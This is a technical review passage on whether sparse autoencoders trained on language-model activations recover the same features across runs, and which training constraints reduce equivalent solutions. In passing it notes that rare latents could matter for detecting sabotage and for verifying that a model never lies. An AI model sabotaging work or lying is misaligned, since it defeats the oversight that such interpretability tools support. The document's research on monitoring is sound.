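Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one SAE, they measured what share of the other 95 contained a matching atom, defined as one with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. Roughly half of the latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and between 8% and 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%.

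The unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction. Each fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for a stable latent, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still increased the reconstruction error much less than removing the stable ones. It also did less harm to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstructions replaced the model's activations.

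Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to mention fragments of words, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of descriptions of stable latents. "Phrase" was more common for stable latents, appearing in 32% of their descriptions and 4% of those of unstable latents.

Within each run, the unstable atoms were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable atoms, and the main directions they spanned in one run also accounted for most of the unstable atoms in another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that seed dependence often reflects different choices of atoms within a shared subspace. However, that subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A subspace of that size would contain around 60% of the squared length of even a random direction.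 The overlap is therefore evidence of shared structure, but it does not locate that structure precisely.

One synthetic test of this explanation used 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and 20 more that all lay in one plane, with eight features active at a time. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but their latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Classical theory gives no reason to expect better, because three or more atoms in one plane violate the spark condition for every k above 1. Concepts that form curved surfaces could produce similar ambiguity in language models.

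Lim and colleagues found that latents whose atoms had close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones, and that this measure of crowding predicted stability better than how often a latent fired. They had expected crowded regions of a dictionary to be less stable, because an SAE should have more freedom to rotate atoms there. The matches did not seem to be accidents of crowding, since a stable latent and its partner fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. This is good evidence that stable latents match individually, but a shared subspace could still explain the unstable ones.

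### Why the headline numbers differ

| Study | Model and SAE | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP, about 131,000 latents | Rows and atoms both at least 0.7, same partner | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP, TopK, 32,768 latents | Rows and atoms both at least 0.7, same partner | 42% |
| Lim and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, TopK, 12,288 latents | Atoms at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 57% |
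| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, TopK, 16,384 latents | Atoms at least 0.7, averaged over 95 other runs | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, TopK, 16,384 latents | Average similarity of paired atoms | 0.80 |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, ReLU with L1, same-size pairs | Atoms at least 0.7 in another SAE | 94% |

Some of these results are closer than they look. The 0.80 is an average similarity, not a percentage of latents. In the same experiment, 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so the percentage above 0.7 is lower and could be near the 75% for GPT-2. The 57% is lower partly because it requires a match in two other runs. Given how recurrence varied among Gerasimov and colleagues' latents, about two-thirds of them would probably recur in both of two further runs. Lim and colleagues also trained their GPT-2 SAEs on half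 as many tokens.

The choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain the gap between 42% and 0.80 on Pythia-160M. EleutherAI reported an average similarity of 0.72 for latents whose encoder rows and decoder atoms matched the same partner and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average was below 0.72. Including the encoder rows may have lowered that average, but the SAEs also differed in size, in the activations they reconstructed and in how the researchers chose the training settings.

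The number of active latents, k, affects stability more consistently than the total number of latents does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the total reduced the unstable portion from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but increased it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In Lim and colleagues' main experiments, on Pythia-70M, the stable portion fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 is the largest value at which the spark condition can hold.

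Most of these experiments may overstate agreement because they presented the data to every run in the same order, which Lim and colleagues note makes dictionaries easier to match. The numbers also measure agreement between atoms and encoder rows, not codes. Nelson and colleagues measured the overlap of codes between runs separately.

### TopK and L1 penalties

The results conflict on which kind of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues found higher agreement for TopK than for ReLU with an L1 penalty on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Braun, Taylor and colleagues had already found in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar features from different seeds on GPT-2. The 94% in the table also comes from such SAEs.

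Gerasimov and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison. A ReLU SAE with 62 active latents per input had 0.3% unstable latents, while a TopK SAE with 64 had 9.8%. The ReLU SAE reconstructed less well, explaining 83% of the variance in the activations compared with 89%. Poorer reconstruction does not account for the whole difference. When a ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 both explained about 86% of the variance, 0.6% of the ReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 5.3% of the TopK SAE's.

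Rarely active latents may account for the opposite result on Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues average over all latents, and their standard SAE had many that almost never fired. If 20% of an SAE's latents match at the chance level of 0.15 and the rest match at 0.9, the average is 0.75, which is lower than for a TopK SAE whose latents all match at 0.8. The ReLU SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues cannot have had many such latents. Song and colleagues also chose each type's settings to maximise agreement, so the SAEs they compared may not have been equally sparse.

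The evidence therefore favours L1 on GPT-2 but does not settle the general question. To do that, researchers would need to train both types on both models at equal sparsity and reconstruction error, and report results with and without the rarely active latents.

In theory, an L1 penalty should increase stability. TopK training minimises only the reconstruction error, so dictionaries that reconstruct equally well with k latents are tied, and an L1 penalty can break such ties. Higher stability under L1 does not prove better recovery, however. In the absorption example, TopK runs with k = 2 could end anywhere between the true dictionary and the fully absorbing one, whereas runs with an L1 penalty should all end at the same wrong dictionary, the fully absorbing one.

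### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if all runs of a given size agreed, the dictionary could still depend on the size. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, using a method they call stitching. They add latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, or swap groups of similar latents between them, and measure the change in reconstruction error.

The larger SAEs had two kinds of latents. Novel latents contain information that the smaller SAE lacks. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. Adding the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Reconstruction latents resemble latents already in the smaller SAE and can replace them. Some are narrower versions of one latent in the smaller SAE, while others resemble several.

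A sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn latents that each represent a combination of features. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent each colour and each shape separately, with two active latents per input. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent and needs only one active latent per input.

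To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of one of their SAEs. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents and uses about four of them to reconstruct each atom. The atom for "Einstein" decomposed into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time. The decomposition is incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. A meta-SAE may also have the same identifiability problems as any other SAE, so its parts are not necessarily more fundamental than the atoms.

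These SAEs used an L1 penalty, and 94% of latents matched between SAEs of the same size. So SAEs of one size can agree closely with each other and still learn a different dictionary from SAEs of the next size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

They also used stitching on two SAEs from *Gemma Scope*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in that collection started from the same random seed, so comparing them cannot measure seed stability.

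### Equal losses or local minima

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to local minima of the loss. Under the shared-subspace explanation of Gerasimov and colleagues, the runs instead reach different solutions with equal or nearly equal losses. Better optimisation would reduce only the disagreement caused by local minima.

Disagreement between seeds is not enough to distinguish the two causes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if they share an objective, have enough data and reach the optimum, and if that optimum is unique up to reordering. When two SAEs disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed, but the disagreement does not show which.

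SAEs with similar reconstruction errors can still have different dictionaries, because reconstruction converges before the dictionary does. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, when training is short, the error can appear to have converged while atoms from different runs are hardly more similar than random ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 50 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE (a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents) reconstructed almost as well as the reference, but only 29% of its latents passed the two-sided test. After 5 million tokens, 2% passed. These percentages may overstate how well SAEs trained from different seeds agree, because in two of the three matched pairs given as examples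 for a ReLU SAE, the latent has the same position in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights.

Longer training removes only part of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the unstable portion fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. This plateau could come from either equal-loss solutions or persistent local minima.

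A more informative measurement would start by comparing the losses of fully trained runs on new data. If the losses differ by more than sampling error, the run with the higher loss has not reached the best solution. However, unstable latents fire so rarely that they barely affect the total loss. If a poor choice of atom increased the error by 5% on 0.18% of tokens, the average error would rise by only about 0.009%. Comparing the losses on only the inputs where the disputed latents fire would be better.

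Stitching could then test whether the disputed latents are interchangeable. We could swap the groups of latents on which two SAEs of the same size disagree, then refit the encoders. If neither SAE's loss changes, the two groups are equally good solutions. If one group gives a lower loss in both SAEs, the run that produced the other group stopped at a worse solution. Each group has to move as a whole. In the four-atom example, rotating one atom and its encoder row spoils the reconstruction, but rotating all four atoms and their rows together does not.

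We could also look for a path between the two solutions along which the loss stays constant, such as the one formed by the rotations of the four atoms. Finding one would show that the solutions belong to the same continuous family. Failing to find one would prove little, because two separate minima can have the same loss.

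## Constraints that reduce the number of equivalent solutions

When many solutions fit the data about equally well, researchers can add a constraint or penalty to reduce their number. Ideally, it removes wrong dictionaries and keeps the true one. Nobody can check this directly on real activations, so most experiments measure whether separate training runs learn more similar dictionaries. But similarity can also rise because training got closer to a good solution, or because all the runs started from the same weights.

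### Tied weights and weight penalties

Tying the weights removes the slack in the encoder rows and the freedom to rescale individual latents, but the four atoms u, −u, v and −v can still be rotated. In SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, Brzozowski and Chung found that tying also reduced the number of dead latents but worsened reconstruction.

Some of the benefit of tying the weights comes from initialisation alone. Gao and colleagues found that tied initialisation substantially lowered the reconstruction error. Most of their reduction in dead latents came from combining tied initialisation with an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error.

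A penalty on the squared size of the weights is a softer constraint. In the two-atom example of encoder slack, the row e₁ = (1, a) gives correct codes under ReLU for every a ≤ −0.75. Its squared length is 1 + a², so a small penalty selects a value of a close to −0.75, where the row exactly cancels the second atom. Under TopK with k = 1, the same penalty selects a = 0, which gives the tied row.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests this penalty on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, with tied initialisation. The atoms' lengths are fixed at one, so the penalty affects only the encoder. Among live latents, the share that passed the two-sided test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents collapsed. At k = 40, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most 330 to about 600. An unpenalised SAE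 with about 1,500 latents might have done as well, but the experimenters did not train one.

The baseline was also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of its atoms had a match above 0.7 in another run, whereas Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents recurred in SAEs for the same model at k = 64. The penalty may therefore have corrected a weakness of this training setup. Steering with a latent's atom moved the model's output towards the described concept in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures exclude latents without a valid description, including 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE.

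### Aligned training

Aligned training fixes every alignment score at 1 but lets the encoder row differ from the atom. Brzozowski and Chung replace each encoder row eᵢ with a formula that contains a freely trained vector rᵢ:

eᵢ = rᵢ + αᵢdᵢ

The number αᵢ must make eᵢ · dᵢ equal to 1. Taking the inner product of both sides with dᵢ gives rᵢ · dᵢ + αᵢ‖dᵢ‖² = 1, so

αᵢ = (1 − rᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²

Geometrically, this projects rᵢ onto the hyperplane of all rows whose inner product with dᵢ is 1. Substituting αᵢ into the formula splits the row into two parts:

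eᵢ = dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖² + [rᵢ − (rᵢ · dᵢ)dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖²]

The first part is a fixed multiple of the atom. The part in brackets is the component of rᵢ perpendicular to the atom, and training can set it to anything. If the atoms have length one, tying sets this component to zero. For activations with 768 dimensions, aligned training removes one degree of freedom from each row, leaving 767.

In the slack example, d₁ = (1, 0). If r₁ = (0.4, −2), then α₁ = 0.6 and e₁ = (1, −2). If r₁ = (0.4, −0.75), then e₁ = (1, −0.75). Both rows have an alignment score of 1 and give identical codes on all the data. The projection leaves the second entry of r₁ unchanged, so every a ≤ −0.75 is still allowed.

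In the four-atom example, the constraint does not remove the rotational freedom that lets different seeds reach equally valid dictionaries. The encoder rows equal the atoms at every rotation, so every alignment score is already 1. This contradicts Brzozowski and Chung's explanation that the method is stable because it removes that freedom. The constraint also permits rescaling, which does not change the alignment score. It does exclude latents with scores near zero, but these mostly belong to poor solutions rather than equally good alternatives.

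Brzozowski and Chung trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with up to about 65,000 latents on 50 million tokens. Aligned training improved reconstruction for ReLU SAEs at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried. In the smallest of these SAEs, the share of dead latents fell from about 20% to almost none. A constraint cannot lower the best achievable loss, so ordinary training must have failed to reach its best solution.

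Atoms from different seeds were also closer to one another throughout training. Fewer dead latents could explain part of this, because dead latents match only by chance and lower the average.

### Ordered sparse autoencoders

Wang and colleagues apply nested dropout to SAEs. Their loss is a weighted average of the reconstruction errors for different prefixes of the TopK code. Each prefix keeps only the latents up to a certain position, so the most useful latents should come first. A Matryoshka SAE, their baseline, uses a few nested groups of latents and doesn't fix the order within each group.

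The recovery theorem by Wang and colleagues removes little besides the freedom to reorder the latents, which is harmless, because the theorem assumes that the data determine the dictionary up to order and scale. Wang and colleagues then argue that any minimiser of the nested loss also minimises the ordinary reconstruction error, so only the order remains to be chosen.

That step can fail even when the dictionary is unique. Suppose the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each occur alone, with strength 1, on half of the inputs, and that k = 1. With the true dictionary, the error is 0.5 when only the first latent is available and 0 when both are. If the two prefixes have equal weight, the nested loss is 0.25. Now let latent 1 point halfway between the atoms and respond to both, while latent 2 stays dead. The error is then 0.2 for both prefixes, so the nested loss is also 0.2. This wrong dictionary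 has a lower loss than the true one whenever the first prefix has more than 40% of the weight.

One test used synthetic data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, where five atoms were active at a time and some were much more common than others. The ordered SAE's atoms had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE and at most 0.50 for the Matryoshka SAEs.

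Agreement between runs was a poor measure of how closely the SAEs matched the truth. Two ordered SAEs had a similarity of 0.66, about the square of their 0.81 similarity to the truth, as we would expect if the two runs' errors were unrelated. Two ordinary SAEs had a similarity of 0.57, higher than their similarity to the truth, so they shared many errors.

The ordered SAE also had less than a third of the ordinary SAE's reconstruction error. Since ordering cannot lower the best achievable error, the ordinary SAE had again stopped at a poor solution. Wang and colleagues found this surprising and ran a second test with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions. When all atoms were about equally common, the ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs reached a similarity of about 0.9 to the ground truth, and the ordered SAE had the highest error.

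Ordered SAEs had mixed results on language models. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the order of latents had a rank correlation of almost 0.8 between runs. The early latents were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but later ones were less stable, and average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. On Pythia-70M, ordered SAEs were more stable than Matryoshka SAEs with randomly sized groups only for about the first 128 latents, and they were less stable than those with fixed groups. Covering many prefixes also takes more compute during training.

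Late latents receive little training because they appear in few prefixes. Wang and colleagues trained two ordered SAEs from the same seed on different text collections, and the resulting dictionaries had a similarity of 0.8 and almost identical order. They suggest that the late latents had hardly moved from their starting positions.

### Archetypal sparse autoencoders and shared starting points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, constrain the dictionary to stay close to the data. They group the activations into clusters with the k-means algorithm and put the cluster centres, or centroids, in the columns of a matrix C. The dictionary is

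D = CW + Λ

Each column of W contains non-negative weights that add up to one, so each column of CW is a weighted average of centroids. In the strict version, Λ is zero. The relaxed version allows small corrections of size at most δ.

This constraint can rule out mixed features. In the earlier example of data filling a quadrant, the sheared dictionary contained the atom (−1, 1), which lies outside the quadrant and so cannot be an average of data points. However, the constraint can also exclude a true feature, as it does in the feature absorption example. The only inputs there are p and p + c, and every average of them has the form p + wc with w between 0 and 1. The constraint therefore excludes the child's direction c but allows both absorbing atoms, p and p + c.

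Both effects disappear if we subtract the mean from the activations. The mean is then zero, and it is still a weighted average of the centroids with every weight positive. Zero therefore lies inside the region that the centroids enclose, and so does a short enough vector in any direction that they span. The constraint then limits the atoms' length but not their direction, and larger activations can compensate for shorter atoms.

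Fel and colleagues reported that the relaxed version was much more stable across runs than an ordinary TopK SAE. On DINOv2, a vision model, the average similarity between matched atoms from different runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for the TopK SAE, with almost equal reconstruction. But their code initializes W as the identity matrix, so every run starts with the same dictionary, whose atoms are the centroids.

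Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, separated the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. On Pythia-160M, they gave each archetypal SAE different random initial weights W but the same centroids. The average distance between an atom and its nearest neighbour in the other run (1 minus the cosine similarity) fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, it fell to about 0.17. The constraint therefore slowed convergence between runs in this setting.

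They also initialized ordinary TopK SAEs from the shared centroids. The distances below are averages over atoms matched one to one, and lower values mean more agreement.

| SAE and starting point | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91.4% |

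Ordinary SAEs with a shared start agreed with each other more closely than archetypal SAEs did and reconstructed better, so the constraint was not necessary for stability. These experiments used only one set of hyperparameters, one layer of one language model, and vision activations from images of rabbits. The constraint might help in other settings, but the original comparison could not have shown that the constraint helped.

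Training runs can thus agree even when the data do not identify a unique solution. Two untrained SAEs with the same starting weights agree perfectly, although no data have influenced them. Training may not remove this agreement, because gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged where the loss is flat. Runs with a shared start therefore also agree on weights that the data do not determine. Agreement is evidence about the data only if the runs could have reached different solutions.

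The similarity measure can inflate agreement too. If the activations have a large mean, vectors that lie near the data will point in similar directions whatever else they represent. Brzozowski and Chung found that the average similarity between different centroids was 0.36 for Pythia-160M and 0.30 for DINOv2, and that both fell to about zero after subtracting the mean. Fel and colleagues describe their activations as standardised, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

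Fel and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on agreement between runs. They made collages of four objects each and checked whether single latents could detect each type of object. On DINOv2, the strict archetypal SAE scored 95%, compared with 81% for TopK. The ablation did not include this test. The centroids alone are unlikely to explain the higher score, because k-means scored only 77%. However, k-means is poorly suited to the task because it assigns each collage to a single cluster.

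Gerasimov and colleagues used agreement between independent runs to initialize a new SAE. They pooled the atoms of SAEs trained from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and started the new SAE from the 16,384 atoms that recurred most often. Recurrence is informative because the original runs started from different weights. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one. But further training moved some atoms towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction and that choosing only stable atoms would exclude them.

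### Feature anchoring

Tang and colleagues implement feature anchoring as a penalty. If w₁ to w_m are known feature directions, they add to the loss

λ Σᵢ (‖eᵢ − wᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ − wᵢ‖²)

where i runs over the first m latents. A large enough λ determines the position, encoder row and atom of each anchored latent. The other latents are as free as before, except that they no longer need to represent the anchored features.

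On the synthetic benchmark with 1,000 features, Tang and colleagues used randomly selected true features as anchors. Recovery rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK SAEs and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK SAEs. The score includes the anchored features, so part of the gain comes directly from anchoring them. Recovery stayed at zero for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Even their anchored latents did not count as matches, so the penalty was too weak to hold those latents' encoder rows in place.

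They also trained SAEs on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. The "true" features were the average embeddings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 30 of them served as anchors. TopK recovery rose from 0% to 24%, far more than the 3% that the anchors account for directly. Anchoring some features could help an SAE find others. But if class averages share a large common component, as the centroids above did, one anchored latent could match many classes. Repeating the test after subtracting the overall mean would distinguish these explanations.

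A more basic objection is that anchoring requires knowing the features in advance. Researchers use SAEs largely to find features they have not thought of, and anchoring gives no direct information about those. Even for a known concept, the average activation may be the wrong anchor, because it includes everything that usually accompanies the concept. In the absorption example, the average activation for "short" is p + c, so anchoring a latent to it would build absorption into the dictionary.

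### Signed codes, better conditioning and a multi-step encoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, each aimed at an obstacle to applying the classical uniqueness theorems. The first selects the k latents with the largest absolute pre-activations and allows their activations to be negative. One latent can then represent both directions along a line, so the SAE no longer needs pairs of opposite atoms. Rotations remain possible, because two signed latents with perpendicular atoms can reconstruct any point in a plane, whatever the atoms' orientation within it.

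The second change is to use their measure of approximate restricted isometry as a penalty on overlapping atoms. With atoms of length one, it equals

(1/|S|) Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where S contains the 2k latents with the largest absolute pre-activations and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different latents in S. In the absorption example, if both latents are in S, the penalty is 0 for the true atoms p and c, and 0.5 for p and the rescaled p + c. It therefore works against absorption there. But if the true features overlap with a similarity of 0.6, the penalty is 0.36 for the correct dictionary and pushes the atoms away from it.

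The third change is an encoder that revises its code over five steps:

z⁽ᵗ⁾ = σ(Rz⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + E(x − b))

The code starts at zero, b is a bias, and R is a trained K-by-K matrix. With E = Dᵀ and R = I − DᵀD, each step would add the encoder's response to the part of the input that the current code fails to reconstruct. The encoder can therefore correct interference that a one-step encoder cannot. Training took about 10–15% longer with 4,096 latents. At that size, R has 16.8 million entries, more than twice as many as E and D together for 768-dimensional inputs. The number of entries in R grows with the square of the dictionary size.

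The following results are for synthetic data with 4,096 random features and for activations from Pythia-160M. Each row adds one change to the row above it. Overlap compares the supports in two runs, where 1 means they are identical.

| SAE | Error, synthetic | Overlap, synthetic | Error, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia | Atom similarity, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
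| Signed codes | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| With multi-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On the synthetic data, the final version was almost perfectly stable. Signed codes had a built-in advantage because half of the true activations were negative. An ordinary TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 latents to represent both signs of every feature, but it had only 4,096. The multi-step encoder made the largest difference to the codes. The overlap penalty made almost none, because random directions in 768 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular.

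On Pythia, signed codes alone gave the most consistent codes but reconstructed slightly worse than TopK. The overlap penalty made the atoms closer to perpendicular but reduced the overlap of the one-step encoder's codes from 0.631 to 0.526. When a greedy sparse coding algorithm computed the codes, the penalty raised their overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, so it made the codes easier to determine from the dictionary but did not help the one-step encoder. On DINOv2, the penalty raised the overlap of the one-step encoder's codes from 0.524 to 0.585.

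The multi-step encoder had the lowest error on Pythia, yet its overlap of 0.375 was below the TopK baseline's 0.398. On DINOv2 the drop was larger, from 0.519 to 0.356. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to optimisation, but real activations may also have many sparse descriptions of similar quality, and a more flexible encoder can reach more of them. Their near-identifiability theorem can't be used to choose between these explanations, because the error is still far above the limit it requires.

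Greater stability did not consistently make the SAEs more useful. In a test that switched off latents to remove a misleading association from a classifier, the ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.381, signed codes scored 0.330, and the multi-step version scored 0.293. Switching off a latent may suit TopK better because zero clearly means the feature is absent. Replacing Pythia's activations with the multi-step version's reconstructions harmed Pythia's predictions least, even though that version had the least consistent codes.

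| Remedy | Freedom removed | Freedom left |
|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | Slack in encoder rows; rescaling of single latents | Rotation of opposite pairs; other wrong dictionaries when there are spare latents |
| Weight penalty | Most slack in encoder rows; encoder components that the data never test | Rotation |
| Aligned training | Encoder rows with alignment scores other than 1 | Encoder slack, rescaling, mixing, rotation and absorption |
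| Ordered SAE | Order of the latents, if the dictionary is already unique | Encoder slack; choice of dictionary where the theorem's assumptions fail |
| Archetypal constraint | Atoms pointing away from uncentred data | Encoder slack; all atom directions once the data are centred |
| Shared starting point | None, although runs agree more | Every equivalent solution |
| Feature anchoring | Position, row and atom of each anchored latent | Almost everything about the other latents |
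| Signed codes | Duplicate atoms for opposite directions | Signs of latents; rotation |
| Overlap penalty | Dictionaries in which competing atoms overlap strongly | Rotation of perpendicular atoms |
| Multi-step encoder | None directly, although it can compute more accurate codes | Choice of dictionary; additional encoder weights |

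## What a learned dictionary can and cannot be said to have found

No constraint that researchers have tried removes every wrong dictionary. Anyone who interprets an SAE therefore has to ask which conclusions would change if training had returned a different dictionary that fits the data equally well. A sceptic could argue that the most important ones would:

1. The training objective admits several dictionaries for the same activations.
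2. These dictionaries disagree about what the features are.
3. Nothing else in the method selects one of them.
4. Therefore, no single training run shows the model's own features.

### How far the argument holds

Rotated atoms and absorbing dictionaries show that the objective can have several equally good solutions, but it is less clear that it does on real activations. Song and colleagues reply that critics who dismiss all overcomplete dictionaries as inconsistent overlook sparsity, which can make such a dictionary unique. They are right about the mathematics, but real SAEs do not meet the theorems' conditions. Runs might also differ because training reaches different local minima. Even then, the sceptic's argument needs only that training returns different dictionaries and that we cannot tell from their losses which is closer to the truth. This is a realistic worry because rarely active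 latents have little effect on the loss.

Some latents recur across training runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that these account for most of the performance on reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents can be partly identified without retraining, since GPT-5 distinguished them from stable ones with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions. For unstable latents, the evidence better supports claims about the subspace their atoms span than claims about individual latents, although Gerasimov and colleagues caution that a shared subspace may not explain every case. The small contribution of unstable latents is less reassuring for safety research, because a latent that fires once in a million tokens hardly affects the average loss but could matter a great deal if it responds to sabotage.

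The premise that nothing else selects a dictionary is true of SAE training, but interpretability researchers can also use other training runs, concepts they already know, and the effects of interventions on the model's output. The test on the word "short" used such an intervention to reject a dictionary that had a lower sparsity penalty than the alternative. This does not show that such evidence ever narrows the candidates to one.

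Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the parts that differ between the equally good dictionaries. Any single run contains whatever those dictionaries share, but that run alone is not enough to tell which parts are shared. In the four-atom example, every run finds the correct plane, along with four atoms that look just as definite. The conclusion also assumes that the model has "its own features". If a concept is a curved surface that several sets of atoms tile equally well, no one set is the correct list of features.

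Paulo and Belrose accept something close to the sceptic's conclusion. They regard SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, whose categories researchers can divide further as needed. They also point out that accepting this view means giving up some researchers' hope of listing all of a model's features and then verifying, for example, that it will never lie, because doing so seems to require a unique decomposition.

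Song and colleagues agree that inconsistency is a problem but treat consistency as an achievable standard. If every run gives new features, researchers have to label them all again and cannot replicate one another's findings. Consistency matters even more when an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders cannot check the features against the data. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" because people use SAEs for steering and oversight. That standard is right for claims to have recovered the true features, but too strict for some other uses, including many cases of steering.

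### Claims that survive a change of dictionary

The table lists five kinds of claim, starting with those that need the least.

| Claim | What it requires | Unchanged across equivalent dictionaries? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding this vector steers the model | An intervention on the model, with controls | Yes |
| This latent predicts a concept | A test on new, labelled inputs | Yes for this encoder, but another run may have no such latent |
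| This subspace carries a kind of information | Tests of the whole subspace against others of the same size | Yes, if the dictionaries differ only by mixing atoms within it |
| This latent is a unit that the model uses | Evidence about how later layers use it, and against rival units | No |
| This dictionary lists all the model's features | A complete and unique list, if one exists | No |

Steering does not need a unique dictionary because its effect depends only on the model and the vector. If g is the part of the model after the activation x, adding a vector v changes the output from g(x) to g(x + v). Another training run might not have produced v, but adding v would still have the same effect. Song and colleagues are therefore too strict when they say that steering assumes consistent features. Consistency is needed only to claim further that v is the model's own direction for the concept.

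A trained encoder's accuracy at predicting a concept on new inputs also does not depend on how other encoders would have performed, because the trained encoder is a fixed function of the activation. Good accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the concept, whichever dictionary a researcher uses.

Claims about subspaces remain valid despite non-identifiability because a group of latents can have a fixed total effect even when the effects of its members vary. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct x exactly and differ only in a group S of latents. The other latents contribute the same amount in both, so the group's total contribution, D_S z_S, must also be the same. A claim about a subspace is informative only if the subspace is small, since the whole activation space contains all the information in the activation.

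The claim that one latent is a unit of the model's computation assumes a particular way of dividing the group's contribution among its latents, and that division changes with the dictionary. The claim that a dictionary lists every feature requires all the divisions to be right and no feature to be missing.

### Which direction is the feature

Researchers often call only the atom "the feature", although Liu and Deng treat the encoder row and the atom as a pair.

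A feature's decoder atom and its encoder row are not interchangeable. In the earlier example of encoder slack, the atom (1, 0) would be a poor detector because it also responds to the second atom. Steering with the encoder row (1, −2) would also work poorly, since it would lower the second coordinate, which is never negative in the data.

A third candidate is the average input on which the latent fires, weighted by the latent's activation, ⟨xzᵢ⟩/⟨zᵢ²⟩. In the slack example, this average equals (1, 0) for every allowed encoder row, so it is better determined than the row. But, like the averages used for feature anchoring, it also includes anything that usually occurs with the feature.

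Which direction matters depends on whether the claim is about steering or detection. A steering claim is about the atom, while a detection claim is about the whole encoder, including the bias and, under TopK, the rows of the competing latents. Calling a single direction "the feature" for both purposes requires evidence that the model reads and writes the concept along the same direction.

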